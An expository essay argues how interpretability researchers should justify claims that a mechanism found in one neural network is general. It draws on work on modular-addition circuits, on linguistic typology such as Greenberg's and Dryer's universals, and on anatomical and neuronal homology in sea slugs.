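# Standards of evidence for claiming that a mechanism found in one AI model is general

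## What it means to call a mechanism general

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values (the weights) and adds up the results, and the last layer gives an output, such as a guess at the next word of a text. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the outputs are good, so the developers don't know in advance what procedure the network will end up with. Interpretability researchers work out that procedure afterwards, usually for one network at a time.

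A mechanism is the set of parts in a trained network that produce a given behaviour, together with the steps they carry out. Calling a mechanism general means claiming that other networks have it too, including networks nobody has examined. This claim is much broader than the original finding and needs a different kind of evidence.

### Heads, features, circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Layers do this through attention heads and blocks of neurons. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, a head computes weights that sum to one and determine how much it takes from each position. Blocks of neurons then process each token separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019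 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge in a picture. Many neurons respond to more than one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper therefore defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

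The same essay describes a circuit in InceptionV1. Some neurons in an early layer detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues claim that these neurons do this by combining simpler curve detectors from earlier layers. The evidence is in the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects a simple detector to a later one of the same orientation, and the positive weights lie along the curve, so the later neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up. Simple detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues also set the weights by hand according to this account and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

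A claim of this sort predicts what will happen when researchers intervene on the model. The most common intervention is ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. If the simple curve detectors feed the later ones, removing the simple ones should damage curve detection and leave unrelated abilities mostly intact. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that all such claims are about cause and effect inside the model. It also argues that results are hard to compare because different papers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" to refer to different quantities.

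A training run produces one model from one random starting point, or seed. Repeating the run with the same design and data but a new seed produces a model with different weights that usually performs about as well. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design, data or weights. Interpretability researchers often use the Pythia family, small language models released for research in several sizes and with several seeds per size.

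### The universality hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) posed, in roughly its modern form, the question of whether two training runs that perform equally well have learned the same things. They trained four image classifiers of identical design from different random starts, and all four scored between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent on the same test. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most closely. The best pairs had correlations close to 1. The worst reached only about 0.3, which suggests that some features in one network have no single counterpart in another. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lower in deeper layers.

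Groups of neurons in two networks sometimes represented the same information but divided it differently among their neurons, as if one network used six neurons for faces and the other five. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a related argument from small language models. It argues that networks trained from two random seeds learn the same features only in the sense that some rotation of one network's internal space lines them up with the other's.

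Olah and colleagues hypothesized that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors in four image networks of different design, along with a less obvious feature that responds to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. They rightly called this evidence anecdotal and the hypothesis speculative. They also saw that correlations like those of Li and colleagues could not settle the question, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures even though they are different features. They wrote that a proper demonstration would require finding matching features over several layers of several models and then showing the same pattern of weights between them.

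Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, came close to that standard by choosing a task simple enough to understand completely. The easiest version is addition on a clock face with 113 hours. A network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to give their sum, starting again from zero after 112. Earlier work had found that a trained network does this with trigonometry. It picks a whole number *k*, sets ω = 2π*k*/113, and turns each input into an angle by storing cos(ω*a*), sin(ω*a*), cos(ω*b*) and sin(ω*b*). From these it computes the cosine and sine of ω(*a* + *b*). It then gives every candidate answer *c* the score

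cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Many values of *k* work equally well, and a network that uses several at once gets a clearer winner, because the scores agree at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of a procedure for any finite group (a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects). The general procedure replaces the frequency *k* with a "representation", a way of writing the group's elements as matrices. In one network trained on the 120 reorderings, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. When the researchers removed the rest of the output, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70 per cent on examples it had not seen in training, so the removed part had been adding to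 the error.

Chughtai and colleagues then compared networks with different seeds, architectures and mathematical groups. The networks consistently used the same procedure, but which representations they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them varied from run to run. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. *Strong universality* claims that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while *weak universality* claims that models share common principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Their evidence supports the weak form and counts against the strong one. Bereska and Gavves (2024) adopted the distinction and read the evidence the same way in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*.

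Whether the weak form is true depends on how abstractly one describes the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reexamined clock addition, where other researchers had taken differences between neurons as signs of different algorithms. It showed that, at a higher level of description, the supposedly different networks, including transformers and simpler designs, all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem (an old result about recovering a number from its remainders). This finding has testable consequences, but a description can become so abstract that the claim is empty. For example, any two networks that add correctly share the mechanism "adds correctly". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, places weak universality at the level of algorithms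 and recurring patterns of computation, and allows the internal representations to differ. That is a sensible limit on abstraction, though it still leaves a lot of room in how to describe a mechanism.

Evidence so far indicates that generality in language models is a matter of degree. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small model configurations from scratch, most of them 50 times with different seeds. They measured how well each attention head matched heads in the other runs by comparing where the heads directed their attention. In one eight-layer model, the average match was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in middle layers were generally the least repeatable. Switching to a training method that restrains weight growth made heads in the deeper models noticeably more repeatable, with almost no change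 in performance. Whether a head recurs therefore depends partly on a setting that a developer may have chosen for unrelated reasons. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see a general trend towards similar internal representations across networks, but add that its extent is not fully known and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure used.

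### What hangs on the answer

Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features, work out each entry once, and recognise it in every later model. If universality mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society "and hope they stop changing every year", which still seems unlikely six years later.

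*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes circuit analysis of large models as computationally demanding and often partial, and tries to predict a large model's circuit from a smaller model's instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility of developing safety techniques on small, well-understood models and then applying them to the most capable ones. This works only if the models share the relevant mechanisms, and the same review reports that some circuits are universal while many are specific to one model or task.

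Recent comparisons give reasons for caution about assuming that a mechanism is general. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in language models with different designs and around a billion parameters (weights) each. The paper argues that if the same holds for the largest models, a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own analysis. It also suggests that models of one class may share a regularity while their individual circuits differ. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, found that the layers holding information about code structure come early in DeepSeek and late in Qwen. Examining only DeepSeek could easily have led to the mistaken conclusion that language models in general hold this information in their early layers.

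According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of interpretability research up to then had covered just three kinds of model: one kind of image network, and the text models built on BERT and GPT.

### From one model to the rest

*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, describes a hypothetical researcher who studies Pythia-14m, a tiny model with six layers of four attention heads each. The researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 link adjectives to their nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox". The difficulty is working out what this finding shows about any other model.

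Suppose heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of one model do a particular job. Heads within a layer have no meaningful order, so there is no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same job even in the same model retrained from a new seed. Other heads in layer 4 might do it instead. Heads in the middle layers of most models might do it, or English-language models might have such heads while others don't. These are different general claims, and the original finding doesn't show which is true. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond.

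Trott borrows two terms from psychology. *Idiographic* research describes an individual case. *Nomothetic* research looks for general laws and treats the cases it examines as a sample from a population. For language models, each member of the population is a combination of a design, a set of starting weights and a body of training data. Both kinds of research are legitimate. Someone who needs to know whether a model used by millions contains a dangerous mechanism has to study that model, and it hardly matters whether related models differ. But Trott argues that interpretability researchers mostly study individual cases even though they mostly want general laws. *Position* (2026), a paper urging more study of how mechanisms form during training, makes a similar criticism and calls most work in the field "fundamentally descriptive".

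One objection to seeking general mechanisms is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in any new model on demand, so nobody will need to generalise. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike to make sense of the results. That seems right, but it implies that with good enough tools, generality would matter less for checking a given model and more for science.

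### Three sciences with the same problem

Biologists have methods for distinguishing inherited similarities from those that arose separately, and for counting evidence when the species they compare are related. Bats and whales both suckle their young because a common ancestor did, while bats and birds evolved flight separately, which is called convergent evolution. Language models can also be related in a fairly literal sense, since developers often build a new model from an old one's weights. Simon and colleagues liken the similarities between separately trained networks to convergent evolution.

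Neuroscientists study a few species, such as mice, macaques and fruit flies, and make claims about brains in general. Even within a species no two brains are identical, as Trott notes, so researchers can't look up a part by an address like "head 2 of layer 4". Instead, they match cells between individuals by the genes they express, by their connections or by when they fire. They also test what cells cause by silencing them and observing what the animal can no longer do. These are the steps that neuroscience has developed furthest. Its choice of species is a weaker model to follow, because convenience has strongly influenced it.

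Linguists have some 7,000 living languages to compare, but languages can resemble one another because of shared ancestry or contact rather than any general law of language. French and Italian share much because both come from Latin. Romanian, Bulgarian and Albanian belong to different branches of their language family, yet all three attach "the" to the end of the noun, which linguists attribute largely to centuries of contact. AI models can come to resemble one another in a similar way when one company trains its model on text that another company's model wrote. Linguists have been most careful about how they word a general claim, in particular whether it admits exceptions, and about choosing a sample of languages that aren't all related.

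In all three sciences, a well-studied single case counts as a description of that case until someone argues that it applies more widely. Interpretability researchers should adopt the same default. Chughtai and colleagues understood their first network in unusual detail, down to the matrices in its neurons, but they still could not predict which representations a network trained from the next seed would learn. Researchers who work on small models have less excuse than a biologist for stopping at one case, because they can run the training again. A second training run is rarely affordable for the largest models, so for now researchers should report a mechanism found in one of them as a fact about that model only.

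## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

Suppose a researcher finds that one network adds numbers by placing them on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and wants to claim that other networks do the same. The claim "neural networks add by placing the numbers on a circle" is too vague to refute. If a critic produced a network without circles, the researcher could answer that it was the wrong kind of network, that it had circles in some deeper sense, or that the claim was only about most networks. To rule out these replies, the researcher has to specify three things beforehand: which models the claim covers, the level of description at which they must match, and how strong the claim is, including whether it allows exceptions.

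The population matters even for this toy task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers in networks trained on clock addition as a "robust empirical regularity" and cites seven earlier studies. One of the seven, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), found circles in only 34.31 per cent of its one-layer transformers and in roughly 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. But Zhong and colleagues deliberately trained transformers with attention at every strength from none to full, and they counted a network as circular only if its stored numbers followed circular waves almost perfectly. Circles may well be the norm among networks of the usual design and still be a minority in this wider population.

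### Greenberg's universals and Dryer's argument

In 1963 Joseph Greenberg published a list of 45 proposed universals of grammar, many of them about word order, that differ in how strong a claim they make. According to Universal 3, languages that normally put the verb first, then the subject, then the object always have prepositions, as in English "to the villa". According to Universal 4, languages that normally use the order subject, object, verb, such as Japanese, have postpositions, which follow the noun, "with overwhelmingly greater than chance frequency".

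Universal 3 is an absolute universal because it allows no exceptions. Universal 4 is a statistical universal because it requires only that a pattern be much more frequent than chance would produce. Both are also implicational, meaning that they have the form "if a language has X, it has Y" and don't apply to languages without X. Interpretability researchers already make implicational claims. For example, Zhong and colleagues reported that most networks that store numbers in a circle use one of two procedures. This claim doesn't cover networks without such circles.

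Dryer (1998), in *Why Statistical Universals are Better than Absolute Universals*, used data on more than 850 languages to argue for claims about tendencies over claims about every language, even though a single counterexample refutes the latter. Evidence can count against a claimed tendency too. Linguists had often written that languages with the object before the verb tend to put adjectives before nouns. Dryer checked this by counting genera, which are groups of languages about as closely related as the Slavic languages. Adjectives came first in 62 genera and nouns in 96, and noun-first order was more common in five of six continental areas, so the supposed tendency did not exist. Later tests of 191 proposed universals supported only about a third of them.

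The evidence supported Greenberg's Universal 4 much more strongly. Postpositions outnumbered prepositions by 112 genera to 7 and were more common in all six areas. If the areas were independent and languages had no real preference, the same type would be more common in all six about one time in 32.

According to Dryer, evidence can count against an absolute universal but never for it, at least if the claim covers possible languages as well as known ones. Dryer had data on 50 languages, from 33 genera, that build comparisons roughly as "Juan than older", and all 50 had postpositions. Dryer still declined to call the pattern absolute and suspected that more data would turn up an exception. Exceptions had already turned up for Universal 3. 20 genera fitted it, but five contained exceptions, including the genus of Yagua, a language of Peru. Universal 3 still holds as a tendency, though the evidence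 for it is weaker than for Universal 4.

Claims without exceptions also tend to be less informative. A linguist who wants a claim to hold for every known language usually has to weaken it. "All languages have consonants" is safe but uninformative. Dryer accepts that physics has exceptionless laws, but thinks languages cluster around common types and thin out gradually, so a boundary drawn at the outermost known case is largely arbitrary. Trained networks seem similar. Bali and colleagues found attention heads that recur to varying degrees, and Zhong and colleagues saw signs of networks halfway between their two procedures.

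The most serious objection is that frequency can reflect history. Subject-verb-object order is common partly because speakers of Bantu and Austronesian languages spread widely. Dryer answers that a link between two properties is harder to explain by history. Languages that put the verb before the object nearly always put words like "because" at the start of the clause, while languages with the reverse order more often put them at the end. If the first languages happened to be of the first type, most languages might still be, but that would not explain why the others more often put these words at the end. This gives interpretability researchers a reason to prefer claims of the form "if a model has X, it has Y" where they can find them.

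### Four levels at which models can match

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels at which networks can match, which they compare to David Marr's levels of analysis in neuroscience. Two networks match at the *functional* level if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They match at the *algorithmic* level if they produce those outputs by the same steps, for example if both are transformers trained to sort words and use the same sorting procedure. They match at the *representational* level if they hold the same information internally, such as each word's position in the text. They match at the *implementational* level if their individual parts correspond, for example if each has a neuron that responds to French. The match can be partial at any level.

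Whether a mechanism counts as general can depend on whether the claim is about individual neurons or algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, and found that between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. This is strong evidence against the claim that individual neurons are general across models, but little evidence about whether the models share algorithms.

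Gurnee and colleagues ask researchers to name what varies between the models being compared: seed, size, design, data or training method. They chose to vary only the seed because it is the smallest change, so the agreement they found between individual neurons is a rough upper limit on what to expect when more than the seed changes.

### One task, several answers

Even on clock addition and its relatives, where the networks are tiny, researchers have disagreed for years.

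Chughtai and colleagues described the algorithm as multiplying matrices that stand for the inputs. They claimed that the algorithm was general, but not that the representations were. When they trained 50 networks to combine reorderings of five objects, most learned the same two representations, some learned others as well or instead, and none learned the six-dimensional one. In Greenberg's terms, the algorithm was a candidate for an absolute universal, and the choice of representation was at most a statistical universal.

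In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same network for the same task but reached a different conclusion about its algorithm. They found that it sorts reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put a given object in a given position. A typical neuron adds one number from each input. The two numbers cancel if and only if the combined reordering puts, say, object 1 in position 5, so the neuron's firing rules out that placement. The 25 combinations of object and position together identify any reordering of five objects. Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions and concluded that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident of one's conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third study, by Wu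 and colleagues, later found both accounts partly correct, but not comparable because the methods differed.

Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms for clock addition, both of which start with the numbers on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires the network to multiply the inputs' coordinates, and attention can do that. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 and the midpoint of 1 and 5 lie on the same line through the centre because both pairs add up to 6, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, whose midpoint is the centre, so networks combine several circles that fail on different pairs.

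The clock algorithm gives a candidate answer *c* the score cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), while the pizza algorithm multiplies that score by |cos(ω(*a* − *b*)/2)|.

Because of the extra factor, a pizza network's confidence in its answer should depend on the difference between the inputs. In a network with constant attention, which drew equally on both inputs, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues raised the strength of attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths.

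Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged this result in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined each group's activity as a whole. In both the clock and pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc that averaging produces. Tests on hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. If they are right, the supposed counterexample to universality disappears without any change of level.

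McCracken and colleagues did change the level, describing all the networks in terms of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, for example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. In their account, the neurons at each frequency similarly pick out a set of neighbouring candidates, called an approximate coset, and the network outputs the answer where the sets overlap. Clocks, pizzas and the cosets described by Stander and colleagues all fit this description.

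| Level | Do networks trained on clock addition match? |
|---|---|
| Functional | Yes, if they all add correctly |
| Algorithmic, in outline | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Algorithmic, in detail | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; yes, for the same designs, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Representational | Only partly: the frequencies vary with the seed, as Chughtai and colleagues found |
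| Implementational | Only partly: single neurons follow the same kind of wave, but at varying frequencies |

Anyone who wanted a yes or a no could get it by choosing the right row.

### Deeper finding or rescue?

A researcher whose claim fails can keep restating it more abstractly until no network could contradict it. Linguists know this problem from the argument over universal grammar, Noam Chomsky's proposal that people are born with a common basis for the grammar of every language. In *The Myth of Language Universals* (2009), Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argued that the proposal's claims were false, unfalsifiable, or misleading in presenting tendencies as strict universals. Their evidence included languages that lack features many linguists had treated as basic. In some Australian languages, for example, words that English would keep together in a phrase can be scattered across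 the sentence.

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition replied that the real universals lie beneath the surface differences between languages. Mark Baker called his reply *Language Universals: Abstract but Not Mythological*. David Pesetsky objected to taking diversity at "face value" and argued that closer analysis had already found unity behind some of the differences on Evans and Levinson's list. This reply is reasonable in principle. Diamond and graphite look very different, and chemists were right to look further, because both are carbon. But the typologist Balthasar Bickel has complained that defenders of absolute universals explain counterexamples away. If a language appears to lack some structure, a linguist can always propose that the structure is there but inaudible, so any language can be made to fit by adding enough hidden structure.

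A new description of a mechanism is an advance if it makes a new prediction that could prove false. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a similar standard for scientific theories in 1970, arguing that a change made to save a theory is progress only if it also predicts something new. An interpretability researcher who moves to a more abstract description should therefore derive a prediction that the old description did not make, commit to it before examining the models that will test it, and state what result would refute the new claim.

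McCracken and colleagues come close to meeting this standard. From their abstract algorithm they derived how many frequencies a network needs. If a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random on a clock with *n* hours, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.9, 8 frequencies are enough for a 59-hour clock and 14 are enough for a 5,900-hour clock, although 2,950 are available for the larger one. The number of frequencies should therefore grow very slowly as the clock gets larger. McCracken and colleagues trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on clocks of widely varying sizes and found that logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. Growth in proportion to the number of hours would have been strong evidence against the prediction. The researchers limited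 the prediction to networks that learn their own encoding of the inputs or have more than one hidden layer, since the simplest networks are known to use every frequency. The evidence is weaker because the prediction and the test appeared in the same paper, so a reader cannot tell which came first.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' comparison of clock and pizza networks is well supported, but their argument is weaker for another design, which receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together. Its activity formed the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions, not a disc. They point out that a disc is a flattened doughnut, and ask whether networks in general learn either one universal shape or some flattened version of it. This is correct geometry, but a doughnut can also flatten into a ring or a line, so hardly any simple shape would count against the claim when it is worded this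 way. Their theorem is much stricter because, given its assumptions about how single neurons behave, it permits only the disc and the doughnut. The theorem is the better claim to defend, since a third shape would show that at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

### The 2026 proposals

Two groups proposed common standards for interpretability claims in 2026. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed results and criticisms after a paper is published, and where the community can turn recurring lessons into guidelines. They also want software that traces each claim to the evidence it depends on. Their sample guidelines include running a method on randomised models to see whether it yields an apparent mechanism there too, and repeating a test with other prompts, datasets and seeds.

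In *Position*, another 2026 paper, Lin and Liu borrow a rule from econometrics. Authors who make a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, number their assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. If they cannot test an assumption, they may instead state what finding would count against it. Lin and Liu propose this because a successful intervention does not by itself identify a mechanism. Replacing a component's output may change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that normally does nothing.

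Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. Another audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found none, but it used a single coder and hand-picked papers.

Neither proposal asks researchers to state which models a claim covers. Lan and colleagues suggest that laboratories express every claim in the same elements: the parts of the circuit, the connections between them, the interventions and the measured results. This list omits the population of models, so a laboratory could follow the scheme and still present a finding about one seed of one model as a finding about language models. Lin and Liu's rule would be easy to extend, since "models outside our sample share this mechanism" is an assumption like any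 other, and researchers could say what would count against it.

### Verdict: adopt the typologists' norm

Interpretability researchers should adopt the norm that Dryer defends and make statistical claims by default, fixing the population and the level before they compare models. A usable claim about clock addition might be: "At least 90 per cent of one-layer transformers with ordinary attention, trained from new seeds until they add perfectly, will form a disc in their first layer of neurons." Anyone with a modest computer could test this claim by training 100 such networks.

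A mechanism present in 90 per cent of models gives safety researchers little assurance about the particular model they are studying, and they may object that the exceptions are what they care about. But claiming that every model has the mechanism gives no more assurance, because nobody can confirm it, and it obscures the risk that a model is an exception.

This norm is easier to follow for networks than for languages. Linguists cannot produce new languages on demand, whereas interpretability researchers can train new small networks after making a claim. They can also sometimes prove an absolute claim from stated assumptions, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did, and then test the assumptions. Absolute claims make sense in those cases, or as conjectures that invite others to look for exceptions. When a counterexample turns up, researchers should not simply retreat to a more abstract version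 of the claim, the habit Bickel complains of. They should record that the original claim failed at its original level, then propose the more abstract version as a new claim that has not yet passed a test.

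## Deciding whether two models have the same mechanism

Counting how many models share a mechanism requires a rule for deciding whether any two of them do. Attention head numbers are arbitrary, so they can't be used to match mechanisms between models. Anatomists had a similar problem when they compared a whale's flipper with a bat's wing, and the criteria they settled on mostly leave out what the parts are for.

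### How anatomists match parts

In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". Biologists now explain such correspondences by common ancestry, but Owen wrote before Darwin published his theory and had to recognise them by looking. In 1952 the zoologist Adolf Remane set out three main criteria for recognising homologues: position, detailed resemblance and intermediate forms.

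A whale's flipper, a bat's wing and a human arm all have one bone nearest the shoulder, then two side by side, then a cluster of small bones, then the digits. The bones differ greatly in length and shape, but corresponding bones can be identified by their neighbours, which are the same in each limb. In a transformer, the equivalent of a bone's position is a component's layer and its connections to the earlier components whose output it uses and the later components that use its output. These connections are harder to trace than the joints between bones because all the components share one residual stream.

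Detailed resemblance can be evidence that two parts are related, even when they are in quite different places. A shark's teeth and the tiny scales on its skin both have a core of pulp, a layer of dentine and a hard outer coat, too many shared details to be a coincidence. The equivalent for two image networks would be finding in both a distinctive pattern of weights, such as the one Olah and colleagues found between simple and later curve detectors.

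The best-known case of intermediate forms is the mammalian ear. Two of its small bones correspond to the bones that form the jaw joint in reptiles. This is hard to see in the adult animals, but fossils show the bones shrinking and changing function, and some early relatives of mammals had both the old jaw joint and the new one.

AI researchers can easily produce intermediate forms by saving copies of a network during training or by gradually changing one setting across a series of networks, but it is less clear what such a series proves. Zhong and colleagues produced a series of networks that ran from the pizza procedure to the clock, and still concluded that the two were different mechanisms. If they are right, an unbroken series isn't enough to make two mechanisms the same. A series of fossils is better evidence because it records a line of descent, and separately trained networks don't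 descend from one another.

### Patterson's three tests

In 1982 the palaeontologist Colin Patterson described three tests that a proposed correspondence has to pass: similarity, conjunction and congruence.

The similarity test draws on Remane's criteria. A bird's wing and a human arm pass because they have the same arrangement of bones, while a butterfly's wing fails because it has no bones. The test also applies fairly well to networks. Two networks trained on clock addition would pass if the neurons' activations in both followed the same kind of wave and contributed to the output in the same way.

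According to the conjunction test, two parts cannot correspond if one animal has both. Patterson's example was an angel, whose having both arms and wings would show that wings are not modified arms. The test fails for networks because they often contain near-duplicate parts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* analyzes a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of brackets. In the first layer, one head tracks how deeply the brackets are nested, another matches closing brackets to opening ones, and the other two carry weaker copies of the same signals. The existence of a copy is not evidence against either head having a counterpart in another network. Animals also have repeated parts, such as vertebrae, but biologists can usually treat them as a special case.

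Features that often occur together are useful for testing a matching rule. A rule that matches detectors by when they fire might pair Olah and colleagues' fur detectors with their dog-body detectors inside one network. If it did, it would be too loose for comparing two networks. Researchers can check for this with little effort by first comparing a model with itself.

A correspondence passes the congruence test if it fits the family tree that other characteristics support. Hair, milk and the small bones of the ear all place bats among the mammals. If bats and birds had inherited their wings from a winged common ancestor, all the other mammals would have had to lose theirs. The correspondence between bat and bird wings therefore fails the test, although the correspondence between the forelimb bones inside them passes. Separately trained networks have no family tree, so the test applies only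 to models that developers built from one another's weights, where it can help show why a correspondence arose.

### One neuron in five sea slugs

Neuroscientists have applied the anatomists' approach to single cells. Sea slugs suit this work because researchers can find the same neuron in different animals. Their brains also have only 5,000 to 10,000 neurons, some up to a millimetre across. *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, a 2023 review, describes a pair of cells that control feeding in a large group of snails and slugs. Biologists have traced this pair to a common ancestor that lived more than 380 million years ago.

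The sea slug *Tritonia diomedea* swims away from predators by bending its whole body alternately towards its back and its belly. C2 is one of three types of neuron that generate this rhythm. Researchers first identified C2 by its role in swimming, but they can't use that role to identify it in species that don't swim this way. In *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues*, Lillvis, Gunaratne and Katz (2012) therefore looked for features that don't depend on the neuron's activity.

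Lillvis and colleagues identified C2 by a combination of features: a white cell body near the root of a particular nerve, an axon that crosses to the other side of the brain and runs through a nerve called the pedal commissure, and a reaction to antibodies against two peptides. They needed the combination because other cells share some of these features. When they put a tracer into the commissure, it marked about four cells near C2, but only C2 also reacted to the first antibody.

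Lillvis and colleagues then tried the features on *Pleurobranchaea californica*, a distant relative that swims like *Tritonia*. Other researchers had already identified its counterpart of C2 from the cell's role in swimming, and the new features picked out the same cell. Three of the five species do not swim this way, and in each of them Lillvis and colleagues found exactly one neuron with these features on each side of the brain. In two of those three species, a white cell next to C2 also reacted to the first antibody, but it did not react to the second and its axon took a different route. Researchers who relied only on colour and one antibody could easily have picked the wrong cell.

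Lillvis and colleagues did not know whether C2 uses either peptide to send signals, but they did not need to know this to identify the cell. Earlier work on one of the species, *Hermissenda*, had described a neuron by its activity and its axon. Because Lillvis and colleagues ignored activity, they could not tell whether that neuron was C2 or the white cell beside it. Some of the stains came from only three or four animals, though the agreement across five species makes up for much of that.

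Activity would have been an unreliable criterion even within one species. *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* (Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues, 2022) reports that fewer than 30 per cent of *Pleurobranchaea* swim in response to a strong stimulus on any given day, and that the same animal may swim on one day and not on another. In animals that swam, the counterpart of C2 expressed the genes for two serotonin receptors, while in animals that did not swim on the day of the test, researchers detected no expression of serotonin receptor genes. A definition of the neuron that required those genes to be expressed would have included the same cell on one day and excluded it on another.

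### The same neurons with different wiring

Corresponding neurons can have different functions in different species. Researchers have matched another of the *Tritonia* swim neurons, the dorsal swim interneuron, across 11 species. Lillvis and colleagues report that it takes part in feeding and in crawling or contracting the foot in every species tested, but helps generate back-to-belly swimming only in *Tritonia* and *Pleurobranchaea*. The hooded nudibranch, *Melibe leonina*, and the giant nudibranch, *Dendronotus iris*, both swim by bending from side to side. In 2011 Sakurai, Katz and colleagues reported that one of the neurons that generate this rhythm in *Melibe* has a counterpart in *Dendronotus* that does not help generate the rhythm there.

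The wiring can differ as well. *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors* (Sakurai and Katz, 2017) showed that *Melibe* and *Dendronotus* swim using neurons that are connected differently. According to innovations-report's *Georgia State neuroscientists rewire brain of 1 species*, the researchers used the poison curare to block some of the connections in the *Dendronotus* brain, which stopped its alternating rhythm of nerve impulses. They then used electrodes in the neurons to create artificial connections copied from *Melibe*, and the rhythm returned. This is good evidence that either wiring can produce swimming, although the researchers restored only the rhythm in the brain and not the swimming itself.

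In their workshop abstract *A natural example of different circuit architectures for analogous behaviors*, Sakurai and Katz objected to the common assumption that related species behave alike because they share a neural design. The title calls the two species' swimming "analogous", which usually implies separate origins, whereas the 2017 paper calls it "homologous". The choice of term doesn't change their finding about the wiring.

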